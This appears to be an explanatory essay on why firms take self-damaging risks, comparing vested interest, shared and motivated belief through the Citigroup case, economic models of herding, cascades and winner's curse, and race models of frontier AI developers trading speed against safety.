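# Why firms take risks that damage themselves: vested interest or shared belief

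## The question and the three explanations

Firms and investors sometimes take risks that ruin them. Economists usually explain this by incentives, meaning that the people who chose the risk stood to gain even if the firm lost. A rival explanation is that these people, along with their colleagues and competitors, thought the risk was small or saw no way to avoid it. Some accounts combine the two, so that people sincerely believe the risk is small, but partly because the belief benefits or comforts them. The difference matters to bank regulators and to governments worried about the developers of advanced AI. They can address bad incentives by changing pay and legal liability, but better pay contracts may not reduce the danger if the cause is mistaken belief.

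Charles Prince, who ran the American bank Citigroup from 2003 to 2007, gave the best-known example. In July 2007 the *Financial Times* asked him about the bank's lending to private equity firms, which borrow heavily to buy companies. Prince said things would get complicated when the music stopped, meaning when easy credit ended, but "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He added that Citigroup was still dancing. Mother Jones' *Citi's Fallen Gurus Repent* recounts that he resigned in November, on the day the bank announced write-downs of $8 to $11 billion. Citigroup came close to collapse and took a taxpayer bailout that Democracy Now!'s *Fmr. Citigroup Execs Appear Before Financial Crisis Panel* puts at more than $45 billion.

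Many readers took the remark as a confession about incentives. Time commented on the day of the interview that even executives who suspected a bubble could not know when it would end, and would be crazy to give up a year or two or three of underwriting fees in the meantime. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) drew the general lesson that risky behaviour wins when risk brings rewards. But Prince also said in the same interview that there was so much liquidity, or ready money, that trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) would not disrupt the boom. If he believed this, he was not knowingly betting his bank. Kay (2008), in *Bankers, like gangs, just get carried away*, called the dancing metaphor sociological rather than economic, and compared banks to gangs whose members exclude themselves by questioning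 the group's beliefs. Kay also pointed out that financial panics are older than Wall Street bonuses and limited liability. This is a good reason not to explain every panic by pay, but it leaves open how much pay mattered in 2007.

Prince later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that the US Congress set up to investigate the crisis, that private equity firms were driving hard bargains and no bank could credibly back away from this lending alone. He said he had therefore suggested that regulators tighten standards for all banks. His explanation is more about the bank's lack of alternatives than about the danger of the loans. Kay partly agrees, but for a less flattering reason: shareholders, directors and subordinates who wanted bonuses would have removed Prince if he had pulled back. So Prince's original remark can express a bank's fear of losing business, a chief executive's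 fear of losing his job, or confidence that the boom would continue.

Prince's remark is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests. He was talking about loans for company buyouts, but the losses that ended his career came from mortgage securities, which banks had pooled and cut into slices. Citigroup had kept the "super-senior" slices, which would lose money only after every slice below them had lost everything. Prince said that people many levels below him made that decision and that he did not know of the positions in 2006 or early 2007.

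### What counts as a self-damaging choice

A self-damaging choice is a decision that lowers the long-run prospects of the firm or investor making it, judged on what they could have known at the time. A risk that was reasonable when taken but turned out badly is therefore not counted as self-damaging.

A firm must choose between two projects. The safe one earns 10 (in millions of dollars, say). The gamble earns 20 with a probability of 90% and loses 200 with a probability of 10%. On average the gamble is worth

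0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 200 = 18 − 20 = −2,

which is 12 less than the safe project. Choosing it is self-damaging even if it pays off, as it will nine times in ten. A firm that takes the gamble once a year, with independent odds each time, has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a single loss, and in those years its managers will look better than their cautious rivals. Economists call this kind of exposure a tail risk: a small chance of a very large loss.

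If the chance of the loss were only 1%, the gamble would be worth 17.8 and a sensible firm would take it. If the loss then happened, the firm would have had bad luck. In general, if the probability of the loss is *p*, the gamble is worth 20 − 220*p*, which beats the safe project whenever *p* is below 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. An observer can't infer from the size of the loss whether *p* was below that threshold.

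Real cases rarely come with a stated probability, so people estimate it in hindsight. Citigroup is an example. In the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), the investigator read out an April 2008 letter in which the Federal Reserve told the bank's board that senior management had "incorrectly discounted the probability" of serious damage from the worsening mortgage market. Prince objected to the word "probability". He said such damage was a remote possibility in the spring and summer of 2007, and he recalled a document that put it at 0.01%. Citigroup was unlucky if that estimate was fair.

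There are reasons to doubt that it was. Prince said that by 2006 everybody knew lending standards were lax, and that some hedge funds had bet against the housing market. Clayton Holdings, a company that checked samples of mortgages for the banks buying them, rejected 28% of the loans it reviewed between January 2006 and June 2007. The banks accepted 39% of those rejected loans anyway, according to figures that the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission published. Some of these waivers may have been harmless, since a bank with strict guidelines will have more loans rejected and then waive more of the rejections. Still, the bad loans were visible, though few people at the banks accepted that the losses could reach the super-senior slices. The evidence available at the time suggests that 0.01% was far too low, but not how much higher a careful analyst's estimate would have been.

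A mistaken belief can explain a self-damaging risk only if the firm should have doubted that belief on the available evidence. If every careful person would have made the same mistake on the same evidence, the choice was unlucky rather than self-damaging.

### Whose loss it is

The gamble in the example is bad for the firm as a whole, but it may still be good for the people who own or run it. Suppose the shareholders have put in 30 of their own money and the firm has borrowed the rest. If the gamble loses 200, the shareholders lose only their 30, and the lenders, or a government that rescues them, bear the other 170. The gamble is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 30 = 15 to the shareholders, which is more than the safe project's 10. It is worth −0.1 × 170 = −17 to the lenders, so the total is still −2.

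This is the effect of limited liability, which caps a decision-maker's losses but not their gains. Company law protects shareholders in this way, and an ordinary bonus contract gives managers similar protection because a bonus cannot fall below zero. A manager who receives a tenth of any profit and bears no part of a loss expects 1.8 from the gamble and 1 from the safe project, and would prefer the gamble until the chance of disaster reached 50%. Lenders who foresaw this would charge more or refuse to lend, so the arrangement lasts only while they overlook the risk or expect someone to rescue them.

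Cheng, Raina and Xiong, three economists who studied Wall Street's part in the housing boom, note that some researchers blame the 2008 crisis on incentives that set managers against their own shareholders, while others stress harm to creditors, taxpayers and society. The two explanations call for different remedies. Paying managers in shares aligns their interests with those of shareholders, but if shareholders themselves gain from the risk, it also gives managers more reason to take it.

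A firm can also add to a danger that it shares with other firms and still prosper, so its choice harms others without damaging itself. The part of the danger that one firm's actions add but other firms bear is called a hazard externality. Prince's defence of the buyout loans fits this pattern. If each bank really did better by lending for as long as its rivals lent, no single bank damaged itself by continuing to lend, but together the banks could cause a crash that hurt them all. A rule binding every bank is the natural remedy, and Prince says he asked for one.

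### Interest, belief and the mixture

A vested interest is a private gain (in pay, shares, status or power) that makes a risk worth taking for the person who decides but not for the firm. It depends on an agency problem, the conflict that arises when someone decides on behalf of others whose gains and losses differ from their own. The mortgage trade before 2008 was full of such conflicts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission explained that a lender that made a loan to sell it earned a commission and knew a great deal about the borrower, but had no long-term stake, apart from its reputation, in whether the borrower repaid.

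Prince denied that this applied to him. He had received part of his pay in Citigroup stock for decades, had kept virtually every share, and had watched the price fall from $52 or $53 to $0.97. This is some evidence for his denial, but company rules had obliged him to keep most of the stock, and he was speaking after the event with his lawyers beside him. He conceded that pay could have pushed people "running a particular desk" to act aggressively. Such desks built up the fatal positions, so his own shareholding does little to explain why Citigroup had them. A large shareholding also doesn't rule out a taste for gambles that shareholders like.

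A shared belief is a view of the risk, or of the alternatives, that people across a firm or an industry sincerely hold and act on. In the example, if everyone in the firm puts the chance of the loss at 1% when the evidence points to 10%, they will all choose the gamble, even without a conflict of interest. Prince described Citigroup in these terms. He said that if he had told his head of trading in early 2007 to sell top-rated securities because of a coming housing collapse, he would have "sounded like a lunatic". Regulators worked inside the bank and did not object, and firms run by lifelong traders, such as Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, made the same mistake. Consistent with this, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the banks that lost most on these securities, Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, had believed their own models and kept the slices that seemed safest. Such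 wide agreement shows that the belief was common, but it is poor evidence that the belief was reasonable, because banks, rating agencies and regulators were relying on one another's judgement.

A motivated belief is a sincere belief that someone holds partly because it is profitable or comforting. Kay argued that the people who sold complex credit products as safe need not have been liars or fools, since executives did not think about questions whose answers they did not want. This fits what Keith Johnson, Clayton's president, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Johnson said he offered the rating agencies his company's data on defective loans, and they called it "great" but turned it down. He presumed they did so because using it would have meant lower ratings and lost business. An analyst who never sees such data can keep giving high ratings in good faith, though the decision to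 refuse it may have been less honest.

### What each explanation predicts

Econbrowser's *Understanding the housing bubble* proposes a thought experiment for telling incentives from mistakes. Would an insider with perfect foresight about their own bonuses, stock options and career have acted the same way? If so, the incentives were at fault. Nobody can run that test, but it suggests others that researchers can run. One is to examine revealed belief, which is what people appear to expect based on choices where they have something at stake, such as where they put their savings. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that people who foresaw a housing crash would have sold their own homes in time or at least stayed out of the market, so they examined the house purchases of mid-level managers in the mortgage-securities business.

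| What to look at | Vested interest | Shared belief | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders' own investments | They sell, hedge or stay away where they are free to | They hold the risk, much as uninformed outsiders do | They hold the risk, and those who profit most from the belief hold the most |
| A change in pay that makes deciders bear losses | They take less risk, soon after the change | They take about as much risk until the evidence about the danger changes | They take less risk, perhaps slowly, and their estimate of the danger rises too |
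| Private against public statements | They admit the danger in private and play it down in public | They say the same in both | They say much the same in both, but leave questions unasked and turn bad news away |
| Deciders who own the whole firm | They choose the safe project, unless lenders or the public would bear the loss | They choose the gamble | They may go either way: a mistake costs them more, but so does facing an unwelcome truth |

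Some of these predictions need qualifying. Insiders may hold a risky asset because their employer requires it, as Citigroup did with its executives' stock, or, if the asset is a house, because they want to live in it. A manager who owns the whole firm has no conflict with shareholders but still has limited liability. In the example, a sole owner with 30 at stake still takes the gamble knowing the odds, and only an owner with more than 80 at stake prefers the safe project.

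Motivated belief is harder to identify because it can look like either of the other two explanations. Suppose a manager would, on a dispassionate view, put the chance of the loss at 10%, but his bonus depends on the gamble and he persuades himself that the chance is 3%. At 3% the gamble seems to be worth 13.4, so he recommends it and invests his own savings alongside the firm's money. A researcher who examines his savings will attribute his decision to shared belief. The firm then rewrites his contract so that he pays for part of any loss. This gives him a reason to check his figures, and he returns to 10% and turns the gamble down. A researcher who sees only the new contract and the new decision will conclude that he knew the danger all along and had acted from vested interest.

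The two causes can also reinforce each other without any self-deception. Cheng and colleagues suggest that firms may prefer to employ over-optimistic people because they cost less to motivate. Employees in such a firm are sincere and have not adjusted their beliefs to suit a bonus, but the firm has selected people with those beliefs to save money. To distinguish this from motivated belief, a researcher has to compare people who have the same information but different stakes that they did not choose themselves.

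## Models in which people see the danger and take the risk anyway

A manager can know the odds exactly and still prefer a gamble that harms the firm. These models show how large the manager's private gain has to be for that to happen, and how that amount changes when competitors would create the danger anyway.

### What it takes to deter a manager

The firm described earlier can earn a safe 10 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of earning 20 and a 10% chance of losing 200 (in millions of dollars). If its manager receives 5% of any profit and bears no losses, the safe project pays him 0.5 and the gamble pays him 0.9 on average, so he takes the gamble.

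Now suppose that the disaster also costs the manager something, such as his job, his company shares or a fine. Call this personal loss *L*. The gamble is then worth 0.9 − 0.1*L* to him, and he takes it as long as

0.9 − 0.1*L* > 0.5, which means *L* < 4.

A penalty of $4 million, only 2% of what the firm loses, would in principle deter this manager. In practice, he may not have $4 million, or he may have left before the loss appears.

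Deterrence is harder when the danger is shared. Suppose rivals' gambles already create an 8% chance of a crash that would hit everyone, and this manager raises it to 10% by joining in. If his pay terms stay the same, the safe project is worth 0.5 − 0.08*L* to him and the gamble 0.9 − 0.1*L*, so he now gambles as long as *L* is below 20. The penalty has to be five times as large because his choice adds only 2 of the 10 percentage points of risk. In general, if his choice adds *d* to the probability of disaster, he gambles while *L* is below 0.4/*d*, so the penalty needed to deter him grows without limit as *d* approaches zero.

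With five such managers, each adding 2 points, and *L* at 10, each expects 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 if they all gamble and 0.5 if none do. But a manager who holds back alone expects 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so he gambles too. For any *L* between 4 and 20, all five take the gamble but would vote to ban it. Prince's request for tighter rules on every bank fits this pattern.

### Short horizons, reputations and bubbles

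The personal loss may be small because it arrives late. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, the economist Jeremy Stein (1989) showed how managers who care about today's share price sacrifice later profits even when investors understand what they are doing. A manager can raise this year's earnings in ways investors can't see, such as cutting maintenance, at a greater cost later. Investors forecast future profits from current earnings, so higher earnings raise the share price. But investors also subtract whatever they expect managers to have added. If they expect managers to add 2, they will value a firm that reports its true earnings of 10 as if it had earned only 8. Its manager therefore adds 2 like everyone else. The share price ends up correct, so the firm bears the later cost without gaining a higher share price.

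Nobody in Stein's model holds a false belief, but the result depends on managers caring a good deal about the current share price, for example because they plan to sell shares or fear a takeover. The later cost in the model is certain. A manager can leave a tail risk to a successor even more easily, because several years can pass before any loss.

Managers also have reason to take the same risks as one another. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), Scharfstein and Stein assume that some managers are able and others are not, and that nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which. Able managers receive real information about an investment, while the others receive noise. Able managers tend to agree because they see the same facts, so employers treat agreement as a sign of ability. One manager moves first and invests because his information is favourable. The next manager's information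 is unfavourable. If she stays out, the disagreement suggests that at least one of them is not able. If she copies him and the investment fails, employers may decide that both were able but unlucky. She therefore invests against her own judgement.

The argument works only if able managers can make the same mistake, since otherwise a joint failure would count against both. It resembles Kay's account of Citigroup, in which Prince would have lost his job by pulling back. It also makes evidence harder to find, because an outsider who sees only the two investments will think both managers believed in them.

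Traders may take a known risk because they expect to get out in time. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003), the price of an asset rises above its worth and traders notice this one after another. No single trader can end the bubble, which bursts once enough of them have sold. A trader who has noticed doesn't know whether he was early or late, so he can't tell how many others are ready to sell. He weighs the gain from holding on against the risk of a crash before he sells. If the price is rising 2% a month faster than his money would earn elsewhere, and a crash would take 40% off it, he holds while the chance of a crash in the coming month is below 5%. The bubble can therefore continue after every trader has recognised it. Some hedge funds seem to have held technology shares in this way before 2000.

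Time's comment that a bank would be crazy to give up years of fees follows similar logic. But the model suits traders who can sell within days, and a bank can't so easily leave a company it has lent to for years. Riding the bubble is also a good bet for a trader who judges the odds correctly. It damages his prospects at the time he chooses only if he overrates his chances of selling first.

### Races with a shared disaster

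Race models combine a shared danger with a prize for arriving first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) gives a simple version for AI. Several teams compete to build the first powerful system. Each has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if *e* is 0, it doesn't care which team succeeds.

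When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety slightly becomes more likely to win, and winning is worth *e* times its safety level. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in *n* if there are *n* equal teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears. The risk can rise when each team learns its own capability. With two teams and *e* at 1, it goes from 50% to 67%, because a weak team cuts safety to make up for its weakness and a stronger team has to allow for this.

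*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win (quoted by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris, 2026). The five managers with *L* at 10 are in the same position. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support regulation to relieve the pressure on themselves as well as out of public spirit.

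As with the banks' buyout loans, the damage is to the group, so strictly no single firm is making a self-damaging choice.

Teams in the 2013 model choose their precautions once. Firms that can observe and respond to each other sometimes do better. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger unless the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and the danger grows or stays the same as that gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

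The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the changing hazard of a race as the constant rate that would make racing equally valuable. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed.

- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its own plan, and lasting restraint is not.
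- If the hazard is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not, because a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1. Within it, both firms prefer restraint, but each races if it expects the other to. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does gets 0.3396, while racing at once gives it 0.3448. That 1.5% difference is enough to keep the race going. Both firms know exactly how great the danger is, and the outcome depends on what they believe about each other.

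An earlier model, Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines those beliefs more closely. It makes stopping permanent and lets each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. In its main case, each of two rational firms would like to stop at once, provided the other does too. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster with certainty. If trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or may race to ruin. Better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop is tempted to wait for the rival to go first.

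### A race with numbers attached

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper, Gan estimates how much competition would speed up such a race. Gan considers three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute (chips, data centres and electricity) for research that makes models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs decide.

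In the model, using a capable system and training a more capable one both create danger, which falls as safety knowledge builds up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a given rival by 2.5 but doesn't guarantee it the prize.

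The scenario's main figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the takeoff period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this race with a common rule that sets a single research share for all three labs to maximise their joint payoff.

| What drives the labs' choice | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
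|---|---|---|---|
| Racing, with both the contest and the hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed, contest kept | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed, hazard externality kept | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

(The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1% share.)

The large gap between 18 and 69 months arises because a lab choosing alone requires each month of delay to remove much more danger than it would under a common rule. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when that probability is small. Under a common rule, labs lose only by receiving their money later, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month, so they accept any month of delay that removes at least that much hazard. A lab choosing alone gains 2.75% from each month it saves, with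 0.25% from receiving its money sooner and 2.5% from better odds of the prize. It also counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it will accept a month of delay only if that removes at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3%.

The share of the extra risk due to the contest depends on which force is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, so the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as much reason to give up any gain from speed. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% when removed first, 20% when removed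 second and 44% on average. The headline figure of over 90% therefore depends on both assuming the higher danger and removing the contest first.

These inputs are illustrative, and some are fitted to the speed they are supposed to explain. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on research, then calculates how strongly the prize must reward speed for that choice to be rational. The 18 months are therefore an assumption, so the calculation can't show that competition causes them. It does show how intense competition would have to be for labs to race despite knowing the danger.

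The labs might instead believe that the danger is much smaller. Gan finds that when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, discounting and the hazard externality push labs past the 50% share even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the same 18 months whether labs see a 75% danger and compete fiercely for a prize, or see a danger of about 12% and do not compete for one.

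Some other results depend on simplifications. In the model, coordinated labs almost stop capability research because their payoff excludes customer revenue and waiting lowers it only slightly. If the common rule may delay arrival by at most 12 months, the takeoff period lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%. The model also fails when the takeoff period is under about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes the 50% share an equilibrium.

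#### One lab's restraint and the White House Accord

Gan calculates that if a single lab cuts its research to the coordinated level of 0.06%, its two rivals slow from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint. According to UChicago Harris, they find that competitors should slow down in response to a firm that convincingly commits to caution, and that all of them can end up better off. But in Gan's model, when one of three equal labs slows slightly, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab is worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less.

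Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with the US President on September 29, 2026. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast anyone develops AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster.

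Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. In the model, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the labs did not respond by raising their research share to 75%. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the chance is 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, labs would race faster, which would cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit.

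Gan does not consider that auditors might affect speed by letting rivals learn of a firm's progress sooner. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh examine the case where a firm's internal models stay hidden until release. The firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track internal progress could shorten the rival's delay in responding. The accord's auditors might do so too, but only if rivals learned what they found, and Gan notes that the accord does not require companies to publish the results.

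### When the disaster would kill the decider

In a bank failure the manager survives, often with his past bonuses. The calculation changes for the disasters that some AI developers and researchers discuss, which would kill everyone, including themselves. Suppose the manager in the example would need 100 to accept certain death, a low figure for someone rich, and proportionally less to accept a smaller risk. He stands to gain 0.4 from the gamble, so he accepts it only if his choice adds less than 0.4 of a percentage point to the risk. He refuses if it adds 2 points or 10, because he would need 2 or 10 to accept those risks. A bigger prize would change his mind, but extra wealth is usually worth less to people who are already rich.

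Some models assume that the decider can't do much about the danger. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* summarises the usual defence of building dangerous AI as the claim that others will build it if "we" don't. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this furthest. A player who waits faces the same ruin if the rival's system fails, so the loss from ruin cancels out when the player compares deploying with waiting. A worse disaster then deters nobody, and even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where players deploy although the expected value, counting the risk, is negative. Tan also assumes that the player who comes second gets almost nothing.

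Fudenberg and Koh conclude nearly the opposite, that a higher hazard makes restraint easier to sustain. The difference comes from what a player can achieve by slowing down. In their model, the leading firm can reduce the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up, and the rival may then choose to pace itself as well. Tan considers a race already under way and assumes by default that the opponent will accelerate. Whether the danger deters a developer therefore depends on how much of it that developer could remove. A leading company has less basis than a follower for claiming that its own choice makes no difference.

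In Armstrong and colleagues' model, whether teams cut safety depends on *e*, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. With five teams, μ equal to 1 and nobody's capability known, they cut safety only if *e* is above 0.2. If disaster means death, a team leader would have to think that, compared with winning, a rival's success is more than a fifth as bad as dying. This might be true of a leader who expects the rival to use AI to seize power, but it's hard to believe of one who would only lose market share.

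In both Fudenberg and Koh's model and Gan's, a catastrophe destroys profits, but the person in charge loses nothing else. Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also took account of losses to society. In Gan's model, a leader's wish to stay alive can be roughly represented as an addition to the lab's value without the prize, since, barring a catastrophe, the leader survives whoever wins. If that addition is twice the lab's original value without the prize, the prize's share of the total falls from 50% to 25%. Gan reports that with a 25% share, and the reward for speed otherwise unchanged, racing labs would spend 8.4% of their compute on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49% instead of 75%.

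A leader might also hope that advanced AI will cure diseases that would otherwise kill him, so that waiting carries a risk of death too. That would be a clear vested interest, but its strength depends on how likely he thinks the cure is and how long he expects to live without it.

A well-informed person who wants to live will join a deadly race only if he believes that rivals will continue regardless, that coming second is almost as bad as death, or that success will bring something worth risking his life for. These are fairly strong assumptions, and any of them may be wrong. In *Racing to Ruin*, two rational firms correctly judge the danger of the technology and would both stop if they trusted each other. They continue until disaster because each wrongly suspects that the other will never stop.

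## Models in which people underestimate the danger together

A firm can also ruin itself when nobody in charge profits at its expense. Suppose the owners of the firm in the running example manage it themselves, have no debts and would pay the full 200 if the gamble failed. The chance of failure is 10%, but they put it at 1%, so the gamble looks worth 17.8 to them instead of −2. They take it, as they would at any estimate below about 4.5%. Better-aligned pay wouldn't prevent this, because their interests already match the firm's.

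A large enough penalty would still deter someone with this belief. If the manager who receives 5% of any profit knows the odds, he stops gambling once a disaster would cost him $4 million. If he thinks the chance of disaster is 1%, the penalty has to reach $49 million, which few managers could pay.

A firm can arrive at such a low estimate without being careless. Suppose it first thinks the chance of the loss is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Its average estimate is 5.5%, so it refuses the gamble. It then watches a rival gamble for five years without a loss. The chance of that happening is 95% if the risk is 1% and 59% if it is 10%, so the firm should now be 62% confident of the lower figure. Its average estimate falls to 4.4%, and it takes the gamble. If the true risk is 10%, the firm reasoned well but had the bad luck to see a misleading record.

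### How choice selects the optimists

Even if most firms judge the danger correctly, the ones that take the risk may underestimate it. Suppose each of ten firms has an independent 20% chance of estimating the risk at below 4.5% and therefore taking the gamble. The chance that at least one gambles is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. The average of the ten estimates may be accurate, but anyone who studies only the firms that gambled will find them overconfident.

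Oil companies faced the "winner's curse" when they bid for drilling rights. Thaler (1988) credits three engineers at Atlantic Richfield with first describing it, in 1971. Each company's experts estimate what a tract is worth, and their estimates are right on average. But the company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner has probably overestimated the value. A bidder that understands the problem can avoid it by bidding less than its own estimate.

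Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, applied similar reasoning to companies that buy other companies. Suppose a target's shares are worth 100 in total and trade at that price. A bidder who values them at 90 makes no offer, since the owners would refuse it. A bidder who values them at 120 may offer 115. Takeovers therefore happen only when bidders value the target too highly, and those bidders overpay. The bidding managers may sincerely believe they are helping their shareholders, but they mistakenly trust their own valuation over the market's.

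If hubris explained every takeover, the buyer's shareholders would lose whatever the target's shareholders gained, and the two companies' combined value would not rise. On average, however, their combined market value has risen when companies announce takeovers, so hubris can't be the whole explanation. It may still explain the deals that destroy value.

Selection also affects a single firm choosing among several projects. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) considers people who reason correctly but start from different opinions. Each chooses the action he thinks most likely to succeed, so he is more likely to choose one whose chances he has overestimated than one whose chances he has underestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* shows that a firm that picks the best-looking of three equally good projects will on average overvalue it by about 85%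 of the typical error (the standard deviation) in its estimates. With 30 projects, the average overvaluation rises to about twice the typical error, so a firm that considers more projects has more reason to distrust its estimate of the best one.

Experience may not correct the mistake. Van den Steen finds that the same people tend to attribute success to their own choices and failure to outside causes. For example, an owner who thinks the risk was 1% will naturally blame a disaster on bad luck. In an earlier paper, *Skill or Luck?* (2002), he shows how such biases hinder learning.

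This account would fail if the firms that declined the gamble had estimated the risk to be as low as the firms that took it did. It also differs from motivated belief in that the overestimate should exist before anyone has chosen a project or has a choice to defend. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if they did not allow for this effect, and so expected too much of what they chose. Selection explains less when a whole industry takes the same risk. If ten firms judged the risk independently, all ten would take it only about once in ten million cases. When they all do take it, their errors must have a common source, such as a shared risk model.

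### Information cascades

Firms can also come to share an error by watching one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how this can happen through an informational cascade, in which people sensibly ignore what they have found out themselves because other people's choices seem better informed.

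Suppose again that the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. Each firm runs a private test that is right two times in three, and the firms decide one after another. A firm gambles if it is more than about 61% confident that the risk is 1%.

1. The first firm's test is favourable. It is now 67% confident that the risk is 1%, so it gambles.
2. The second firm sees this and infers that the first test was favourable. Its own test is favourable too, which makes it 80% confident, so it gambles. With an unfavourable test it would have been 50% confident and would have refused.
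3. The third firm's test is unfavourable. But it infers two favourable tests from the earlier gambles, and two against one leaves it 67% confident. It gambles against its own evidence.
4. The fourth firm learns nothing from the third, which would have gambled whatever its test showed. It is in the same position and also gambles, as does every firm after it.

If the true risk is 10%, ten firms have about a 14% chance of falling into this cascade. If they pooled their ten tests before deciding, they would wrongly choose the gamble about 8% of the time.

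A cascade can look like Scharfstein and Stein's herding, in which a manager protects her reputation by copying a decision she thinks is wrong. But the third firm in a cascade believes the earlier firms are probably right, and its gamble is a good bet on the evidence it has, so the choice isn't self-damaging. It becomes self-damaging if firms overestimate how much the earlier gambles reveal. A tenth firm with an unfavourable test might treat nine earlier gambles as nine favourable tests and put the odds in favour of the lower risk at 256 to 1. The correct odds are still 2 to 1, because only the first two gambles revealed anything about the firms' tests.

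Cascades are fragile because they rest on little information. In the example, if somebody published a single unfavourable test, the next firm would go back to relying on its own test. A belief that survives much public bad news therefore needs another explanation. Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, makes this objection about the 2008 crisis, when the major firms and their regulators could easily obtain figures on household debt, undocumented loans and rising defaults. He adds that cascades are rare and short-lived in experiments, because people give too much weight to their own information.

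### Bénabou's model of collective denial

Bénabou borrows the word "groupthink" from the psychologist Irving Janis, who used it to describe the thinking behind several disastrous policy decisions. Everyone in his model sees the same news, so nobody can infer private information from other people's behaviour. Errors spread because each person's willingness to face bad news depends on what the others will do about it.

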